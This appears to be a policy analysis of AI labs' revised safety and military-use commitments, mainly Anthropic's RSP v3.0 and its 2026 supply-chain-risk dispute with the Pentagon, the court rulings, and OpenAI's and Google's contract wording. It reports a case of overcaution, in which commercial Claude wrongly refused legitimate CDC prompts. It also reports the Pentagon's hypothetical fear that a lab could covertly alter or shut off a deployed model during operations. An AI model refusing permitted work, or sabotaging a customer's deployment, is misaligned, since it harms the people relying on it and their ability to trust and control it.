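| November 2024 | Meta | Exempted US defense agencies and their contractors from Llama's military ban | American security and competition with China | Contractors gained access at once |
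| February 2025 | Google | Removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance | Democracies should lead in AI | Pentagon award in July 2025; GenAI.mil in December 2025 |

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's most disputed revision was to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it first published in September 2023, rather than to its rules on military use. Early versions of the RSP tied levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it was supposed to stop. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's earlier description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic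 harm" without adequate protections.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published on February 24, no longer contains that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations now include protection against model theft by governments, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company kept its existing safeguards and promised a public Risk Report every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as not binding.

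An appendix to Anthropic's policy still contains some conditional promises to delay. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of past AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop delaying once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. The policy does not require a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when outsiders would most want a lab to have committed to one.

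In April, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks pausing is appropriate. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, Washington had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. RAND, a policy research institute, had reported that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic adds in the policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Williams and Freund note that the old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive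 not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding would have triggered very expensive measures.

Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy was a weaker commitment than it sounded. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and a footnote in the second version let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the old exception applied when a rival got there first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold before anyone else.

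Some Anthropic employees had also described the commitment as firm. thezvi reproduces written comments by one employee, Evan Hubinger, who scolded a critic for finding the conditions for a pause unclear and quoted the sentence containing the words "we commit to pause". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, though his memory could be selective.

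### The same week as the Pentagon ultimatum

On the day Anthropic published the new RSP, Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum to remove the limits on military use by that Friday. Amodei refused on Thursday. Within three days, the same leadership had given up a catastrophic-risk commitment but kept two use restrictions, even though keeping them put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk.

Many journalists suspected a connection between Anthropic's revision of its safety pledge and the Pentagon's pressure campaign. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* described the revision as coming in the wake of the campaign. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had told the Wall Street Journal the two were unrelated, but found it "hard not to read the change in that light". Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* also cites an unnamed source who said the same as Anthropic.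 These denials are weak evidence, because Anthropic would probably have denied a connection even if there was one.

Anthropic's promise to pause training did not stand in the way of the surveillance or autonomous weapons uses the Pentagon was asking for, so Anthropic conceded nothing to the Pentagon by dropping it. Anthropic also published its first Risk Report and roadmap with the new policy, and such documents take time to prepare. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had by his own account been pushing for it for about a year. An indirect connection is more plausible, because Anthropic's announcement of the change blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate", and the administration that threatened the company was largely responsible for that climate.

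The week counts against assuming that a lab that keeps one kind of commitment will also keep the other. Anthropic's actions on Tuesday were evidence that it would not stop building a dangerous model, but its refusal on Thursday showed that it would not give way on everything. A reader who judged the company by either day alone could have been wrong about the other kind of commitment. One company in one week cannot establish how closely the two kinds of commitment go together in general.

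The difference has fairly ordinary explanations. Keeping the use restrictions put a customer at risk, while keeping the pause commitment put Anthropic's lead over rivals at risk. The use restrictions were also easier to apply, because Anthropic knew what the Pentagon was asking for and could say no. The pause depended on a danger threshold that the company's tests could not reliably detect. thezvi gives Anthropic credit for standing up to the Pentagon and concludes that there is more hope for a stand a lab takes now than for one it promises to take later.

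### Broken promises or ordinary policy-making

Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted about six years and eight months, and Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted two years and five months. Some critics argue that if a company rewrites one promise once keeping it would hurt, outsiders should expect it to do the same with its other promises. thezvi points to an earlier example, in which Anthropic employees encouraged the belief that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It later did, and critics were told that it had never promised not to.

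The critics are right about the promises that labs rewrote, but their point doesn't extend to all promises, because Anthropic kept its use restrictions under heavy pressure that same week. It makes more sense to doubt a promise when it faces the same kind of pressure that led the lab to abandon an earlier one. Anthropic gave way to competition, so people should put less faith in any promise that would make it fall behind its rivals. OpenAI and Google removed limits on military use, which is a reason to doubt the limits they still have on it. OpenAI, for example, set its three red lines in 2026, two years after deleting a much broader rule.

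Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one. Williams and Freund worry that some of them will use Anthropic's revision of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.

Defenders of the revision reply that a good policy has to change as people learn. Anthropic has always called the RSP a living document. It had published eight versions by May 2026, with a record of the changes, and its board must approve each revision. Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about version 3.0, in which Anthropic dropped the commitment and explained why, but they came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. Or it could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have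 tempted it to play down the risk its own models added. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they lost less confidence in it than people who had believed the promise.

Critics and defenders partly agree. thezvi thinks Anthropic broke important promises, but thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep them. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and agrees with abandoning it. Both still want Anthropic to lose some trust, because people had relied on what it said.

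It matters how openly a lab explains a revision, and the labs varied widely. OpenAI changed its page without an announcement and mentioned national security only in a follow-up email. Google published an essay that left out the pledges it had removed. Anthropic did much better, publishing a long explanation and the full text of the new policy. But its announcement does not use the word "pause", so a reader who did not know the old policy could easily miss that the company had dropped a commitment to stop.

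An open explanation is a reason to believe what a lab says about its intentions, but not that it will accept a large loss to keep its next promise. Anthropic's rewrite could reasonably make someone think the company more honest and its commitments less firm. Anthropic might have lost less trust if it had been as frank earlier. Williams and Freund mostly defend the change, but they say Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. In the experiments by Huppert and colleagues, people trusted absolute promises more than qualified ones, which suggests why a company might let such an impression stand.

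### Timing and motive

The published texts are good evidence of the order of events. OpenAI and Google removed their bans before they won their Pentagon awards, and Anthropic wrote its exceptions before the Palantir partnership. The same sequence would result if a company deleted a rule to win a contract, if its leaders changed their minds about national security and received an offer later, or if it tidied up a vague rule for its own reasons. Internal drafts, emails and negotiation records might show which of these happened, but labs rarely publish them.

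The timing of a policy change does not show why a lab made it. Anthropic's revision and the Pentagon's ultimatum came on the same day, but there is little evidence that either caused the other. OpenAI's change came a year and a half before its large award, yet the evidence of a defense motive is much stronger in its case, because a company spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted to make room for national security work. Labs also edit their policies often, and people tend to remember the edits that preceded a military contract.

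Practice can change while the public text stays the same. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still contained the 2024 clause about government customers, with little or no change. Anthropic had described the exceptions in 2024 as covering foreign intelligence analysis, but by February 2026 Amodei was listing operational planning among Claude's uses at national security agencies. Either Anthropic had agreed to wider exceptions in its contracts or it was interpreting the old ones broadly, and comparing the two public policies would not have shown which.

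## Anthropic's refusal, and how the Pentagon, courts and lawmakers read it

Anthropic's lawsuits revealed terms it had agreed with the Pentagon that its public usage policy did not show. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a separate policy for the companies that ran Claude on Pentagon platforms. By January 2026 that policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had therefore agreed to wider exceptions than it had announced in 2024. It had always kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and in February 2026 it refused to drop them despite a direct threat from the defense secretary.

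Pentagon officials, judges and a senator have since explained in writing how they interpreted that refusal. Their reasoning is some of the best evidence of how officials judge a lab's commitments, though much of it comes from litigation, where each side had reason to choose its arguments carefully.

### How the military used Claude

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had run Claude Gov since March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced it. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Both prohibitions applied throughout, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had recorded them as a security concern before March 2026. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, an Oxford University commentary, Rosen points out that the Trump administration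 itself accepted the prohibitions when it awarded the July 2025 contract.

Anthropic had little power to enforce the prohibitions and no direct way to check whether the Pentagon was following them. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect a harmful request and intervene. On Claude Gov, the equivalent system only records risk scores, without affecting the model's answers. Anthropic cannot see those scores or the Pentagon's prompts. Lin called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit".

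The military reportedly used Claude in the January 3, 2026, operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog's summary of the later appeals court opinion, says that according to news reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Accounts of this exchange differ. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which made him doubt that the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the job. She found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon,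 before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

The military kept using Claude after its relationship with Anthropic broke down. Rosen mentions reports that, at the time of the designation, the Pentagon was relying on Claude extensively in the war with Iran.

### From the January memo to the designation

The argument over contract terms began before Hegseth's January strategy. In the fall of 2025 the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, in a memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Rosen quotes another line from it, that "the risks of not moving fast enough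 outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the work of making a model reliably do what people intend.)

Amodei and Michael had been emailing about the terms since early December, and their emails became public in one of the lawsuits at the end of June. Amodei based his arguments on what Anthropic knew about its own model. He raised Claude's unreliability, which he later cited in public as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, and warned that in surveillance work it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On January 15 he wrote that the proposals reflected Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and not any doubt about the Pentagon's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

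Constantin (2026) concluded in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* that the two men were really arguing about who decides how the military uses advanced AI. Each side also wanted the other to rely on its judgment. The government later cited one of Michael's emails as evidence that it had begun to lose trust in Anthropic, but Lin found that Michael was asking Anthropic in that email to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

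Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it.

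Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He claimed in his statement that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations", which is hard to reconcile with the reports about Venezuela unless the executive had only asked a question.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3 under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic received its notice on March 4. That same day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

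They did not reach a deal. The 180 days ran out at the start of September, and Vincent reported that month that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

### Why the Pentagon treated a promise as a danger

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasoning in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would need to call it in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity and becoming hostile in the press, and he brought up the executive's question about a military operation. He concluded that Anthropic might disable Claude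 or change its behavior during a war if it felt someone had crossed its red lines.

This argument only works if Anthropic means what it says, because the Pentagon would have had nothing to fear from a lab it expected to give way. Michael's memo is therefore a rare case of an official treating a safety commitment as highly credible and counting that against the company. Anthropic was predictable but not trusted, like the boss in Mayer and colleagues' example.

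In court, the government's lawyers took this reasoning further, writing that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared Anthropic the penalties. The government's argument implied great confidence that Anthropic would defend its red lines even after signing them away, but almost no trust in its honesty, since defending them would mean breaking a contract and deceiving its customer.

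Hegseth, by contrast, publicly accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling", which normally means displaying values that one doesn't hold strongly. A company that didn't hold its values strongly would be unlikely to sabotage a military operation over them, so the two accusations imply opposite views of how sincere Anthropic was. Hegseth may simply have been angry and not trying to be consistent.

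There are reasons to doubt that officials believed the sabotage theory. Hegseth said nothing about unsafe or insecure models at the February meeting, and Michael was still trying to close a deal two days after he wrote the memo. The theory also changed. On March 17 Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were warning of "model poisoning", meaning hidden changes in a new version. The government did not rebut evidence Anthropic had submitted that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before use.

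### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts because it rested on two laws. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenges to the designation under Section 3252, a defense procurement law, to Trump's order, and to Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. She suspended all three on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and had acted arbitrarily and outside the statute. Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers.

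Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left "trust" as the only concern specific to Anthropic. Lin found no explanation of why Anthropic's "forthright insistence" on its restrictions made the Pentagon fear that the company would become a saboteur.

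Her reasoning fits how people ordinarily judge honesty. A company that planned to cheat would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. Anthropic instead refused in public, which meant giving up a contract and drawing attention to its disagreement. If anything, the refusal was mild evidence that it would not commit sabotage.

Lin did not decide whether the two prohibitions were wise or whether Anthropic is trustworthy in general, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Her findings about what Anthropic can do to a deployed model rest on statements from the company's own executives rather than a technical inspection. Those statements were enough for the lawsuit because the government failed to contest them.

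### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

Hegseth made the other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged it directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, because Congress gave that court sole jurisdiction over such challenges. On April 8 the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

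Many people with government experience supported Anthropic in court. The Clearinghouse lists briefs backing the company from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, former national security officials and 149 former judges, as well as one from OpenAI and Google employees.

At the May hearing, two of the three judges were as worried about AI models in general as about Anthropic. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25, in No. 26-1049, Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

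The 2018 law defines risk more broadly than Section 3252 does, covering the possibility that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, explains how the majority used this wording. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, and Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version to decline certain tasks.

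The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic was dishonest. Katsas wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He found Anthropic's assurance that it had no "kill switch" insufficient, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape how each of them behaved. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the opinion on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

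The majority had some evidence that safeguards can interfere with government work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the court's observation that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw nothing malicious or even careless in the incident. It is much stronger evidence that safety training can wrongly block legitimate work than that Anthropic would sabotage a customer.

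The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin thought the Pentagon wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the dispute can be seen as a test of a use restriction, since Anthropic was excluded for insisting on one. If Lin is right, Anthropic was punished mainly for its public criticism, and a quieter refusal might have had much milder consequences.

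Henderson argued in dissent that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", limit its meaning to subversive and deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" a product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

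| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Would Anthropic sabotage Claude? | The Pentagon gave no good reason to think so | The majority did not need to decide |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
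| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2-1 |

The rulings conflict less than the headlines about them did. *Bot Mutiny* notes that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and that neither court found that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its model. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

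If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the next lab's refusal of the Pentagon's terms would be stronger evidence of commitment than before, because labs now know they could receive the designation for refusing. Acceptance would be weaker evidence of indifference, since even a committed lab might give in to such a serious threat. Refusals will probably also become rarer.

### Does the refusal prove that Anthropic is principled?

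Anthropic told Lin's court that giving up the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The company has never claimed to object to war, and skeptics can point out that it was already doing extensive military work, including offensive cyber operations, and had spent 18 months obtaining a clearance for more. But that business also gave Anthropic more to lose than a lab with no defense customers, which could have refused the same terms and lost almost nothing.

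A more serious problem is that the dispute covered only two uses. Anthropic had given up most of its other restrictions in the fall, when the Pentagon asked it to. The negotiations showed that it would keep two limits under great pressure but drop many others under much less. Anthropic may never have cared about the others, or may have considered them unsuitable for a military customer, but an outsider should not assume that it would keep a restriction in its public policy if the Pentagon asked it not to. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, Anthropic was willing to allow exceptions even to the two red lines, provided that it approved each one.

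Refusing may also have benefited Anthropic financially. The government's lawyers argued that the company had suffered little, since its revenue and valuation rose in the months after the designation. Lin replied that she had suspended the penalties for most of that time. Anthropic had estimated that, with the penalties in force, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in total in 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. These figures come from Anthropic, which as a litigant had reason to make the damage look large.

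Anthropic's motives should be judged mainly by what it expected on February 26. Hegseth had already threatened it with the designation, but it could only guess whether sympathetic customers would follow. A company interested only in revenue seems very unlikely to have taken that risk. Anthropic may well have calculated that giving in would hurt it too, because staff who joined for its principles might leave. Even then, the refusal could still be evidence of commitment. Under Spence's model, a signal separates committed labs from imitators when committed labs lose less by sending it, and a committed lab would lose less by refusing because it would keep staff of this kind.

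A skeptic could also see the refusal as a bargaining move, since the two sides were still exchanging drafts six days later. Lin quotes Michael's "very close" email but does not say which side had moved, so Amodei may have been ready to compromise. The earlier emails are evidence that he was not bluffing. He took the same position in private as in public, and he kept offering to help the Pentagon replace Claude, which would be a risky offer from someone who wanted to keep the contract on any terms. In a leaked memo to employees dated February 27, he also dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new agreement as "safety theater", but this is weaker evidence of sincerity because he needed his staff's loyalty that week.

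On balance, the refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic would defend these two limits against a powerful customer, but only weak evidence that it would defend its other use restrictions, since it had already dropped many of them.

### Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels

Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth about the designation on March 23 and about the Pentagon's new AI contracts on July 6. In March, she argued that a standard of all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. In July, she cited reports that officials hoped the deals with eight other companies would push Anthropic to give up its reservations. She asked what safeguards each contract contained on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and whether all eight companies had the same terms. She also asked whether the Pentagon was using AI to select targets or to analyze commercially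 purchased data about Americans. She gave Hegseth two weeks to reply.

Warren clearly preferred Anthropic's limits to the Pentagon's standard, but her complaints and questions don't depend on whether Anthropic is sincere. She wanted to read the contracts, which is sensible because a written limit that Congress can inspect is more useful to a senator than an opinion about a company's character.

A law would bind the Pentagon more firmly than a contract or Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can revise without Congress. Rosen mainly argues that labs have been filling gaps in the law with contract terms, which are a poor substitute for legislation. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two limits into law, an "any lawful use" clause would exclude both uses. Nobody would then have to guess whether a lab would refuse the Pentagon's demands, although someone would still have to check that the military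 was obeying the law.

Foreign governments gain less from the limits. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibit mass surveillance of people outside the United States, a source of tension with American allies since Edward Snowden's disclosures about US intelligence. Allies that use Claude on shared military systems also have to work out whether the designation affects them. Britain's defense ministry, for example, gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir.

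Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is a government or a private company. A classified version of Claude or ChatGPT built only for the Pentagon would therefore fall outside the Act. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must still assess and reduce serious risks, and also having a military customer does not exempt them. European regulators therefore have a legal reason to examine a lab's catastrophic-risk measures, but not its stance on American weapons.

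### Did officials judge other safety claims differently?

Michael's memo comes closest to an example. He started from Anthropic's stance on two military uses and concluded that the Pentagon could not rely on the integrity of Anthropic's models. Model integrity is a separate matter, closer to a catastrophic-risk commitment. Anthropic's assurances that it lacked access to deployed models did not change the Pentagon's position. But Lin concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext. If she is right, the memo shows what officials found useful to say about Anthropic and is poor evidence of what they believed.

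The government's next actions suggest that officials still took Anthropic seriously on safety despite the quarrel over red lines. Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos on April 7, five weeks after the designation, and had already briefed senior officials at several agencies by then. Ten days later, Amodei and White House officials held what Anthropic described as "productive and constructive" discussions about working together on the model. According to news reports from around that time, cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy Mythos while the White House budget office prepared rules for other agencies.

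Their interest doesn't prove that they trusted Anthropic, because government experts could try Mythos themselves, and an agency that badly wants a tool may use it without believing its maker's promises. The White House and the agencies also had different needs from Michael's office, so one part of the government could have distrusted Anthropic while another did not.

None of the other officials considered whether Anthropic's refusal made it more likely to withhold a dangerous model, or whether the eight companies on the Pentagon's list were less likely to do so. Lin and the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's powers and motives, and Warren asked the Pentagon about its own testing of the models, not about any lab's safety framework.

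## What the signed contracts say, and who can check them

OpenAI signed a contract with the "all lawful purposes" language that Anthropic had refused, but said the Pentagon still could not cross OpenAI's red lines. Google accepted similar language two months later. Neither company has published its full contract, so outsiders have to judge these promises from excerpts, leaks and redacted pages.

A promise about how the military will use a model is more credible if outsiders can read the text, the text binds the government, the lab can detect a breach, and the lab can do something about it. Few promises do well on all four. Anthropic's old terms, for example, had strict wording but gave the company no way to see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

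### OpenAI's red lines and its contract wording

Altman announced OpenAI's agreement on February 27, 2026, and the company published a long defense of it the next day. OpenAI argued that its three red lines, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, were safer than Anthropic's limits because they did not depend on contract terms alone. The company said it would also use cleared staff, serve its models only from the cloud and never on devices such as drones, and keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring programs around a model.

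The contract wording that OpenAI published is narrower than the red lines. The ban on the Pentagon using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so the clause may not block such a weapon if the Pentagon approves it under its own policy. The clause on high-stakes decisions is similarly limited to decisions that already require human approval. On surveillance, the original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

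Critics first targeted the surveillance clause. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* pointed out that monitoring would no longer be "unconstrained" if it had almost any constraint, and that the Pentagon might not regard data it had bought as private. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys bulk smartphone location data and does not think it needs a warrant. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, insisted that the agreement did not permit analyzing such data but could not name the clause that forbade it. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, conceded that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets" but maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

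According to Axios' *Scoop*, Altman soon approached Emil Michael to rework the contract, and on March 2 he told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed an agreement that "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system to conduct surveillance of Americans. In a second sentence, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its services. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the surveillance wording "a significant improvement" but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

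### How much the March wording forbids

The amendment is puzzling because the Pentagon had just broken off talks with Anthropic, reportedly over this kind of purchased data. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The Pentagon may have objected more to Anthropic than to its terms. The amendment's wording may also allow the Pentagon to do more than it appears to.

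Brad Carson, the former Army official who doubted OpenAI's promise about intelligence agencies, looked for loopholes in the clause by playing an "evil" Pentagon lawyer. thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* reproduces the exercise. Carson's lawyer would begin with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the clause cites and which uses "surveillance" to mean intercepting communications. On that reading, running purchased location records through ChatGPT would not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to get around, but both suggest watching someone over time, so a single query asking who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York might be allowed. The lawyer would also ask why the clause states what the Department "understands" instead of simply prohibiting the conduct.

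Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, found similar gaps. The government has argued for more than a decade that searching data it already holds is not surveillance. It also generally treats Americans' data in bulk purchases as incidental, so the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" matter. Laperruque cites the military's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military would have obtained sensitive records on nearly a million Americans without deliberately tracking any of them.

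These are hostile readings, and Carson doesn't claim the Pentagon will adopt them. He thinks the clause is an improvement if both sides carry it out in good faith, since current law lets intelligence agencies analyze purchased data about Americans. The amendment is decent evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but much weaker as protection against an official determined to get around it.

Outsiders also don't have a signed copy. Axios reported on March 2 that the two sides had not formally signed the new language, and the latest OpenAI contract that Biddle describes is dated February 27, too early to contain it. The exclusion of intelligence agencies is even harder to assess, because OpenAI published only a description of it. Laperruque asks whether the exclusion would stop an intelligence agency from getting another part of the Pentagon to run queries for it, and whether it would cover a joint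 task force that includes intelligence staff.

OpenAI also maintains that its contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen its restrictions. This matters because the president has ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts that OpenAI appears to be wrong. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, notes that the contract cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, which gives OpenAI's reading some support. The published surveillance terms do not date the version of each law that applies.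 Tillipman thinks the answer depends on language that OpenAI has not released.

### Google's terms

Google signed its deal for classified work on Monday, April 27, 2026. A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026), and Google confirmed that it had amended its existing contract. The deal's wording is less certain because it is known mainly from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Reuters could not verify that report, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post.

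According to the report, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for weapons that act autonomously, and the sentence ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

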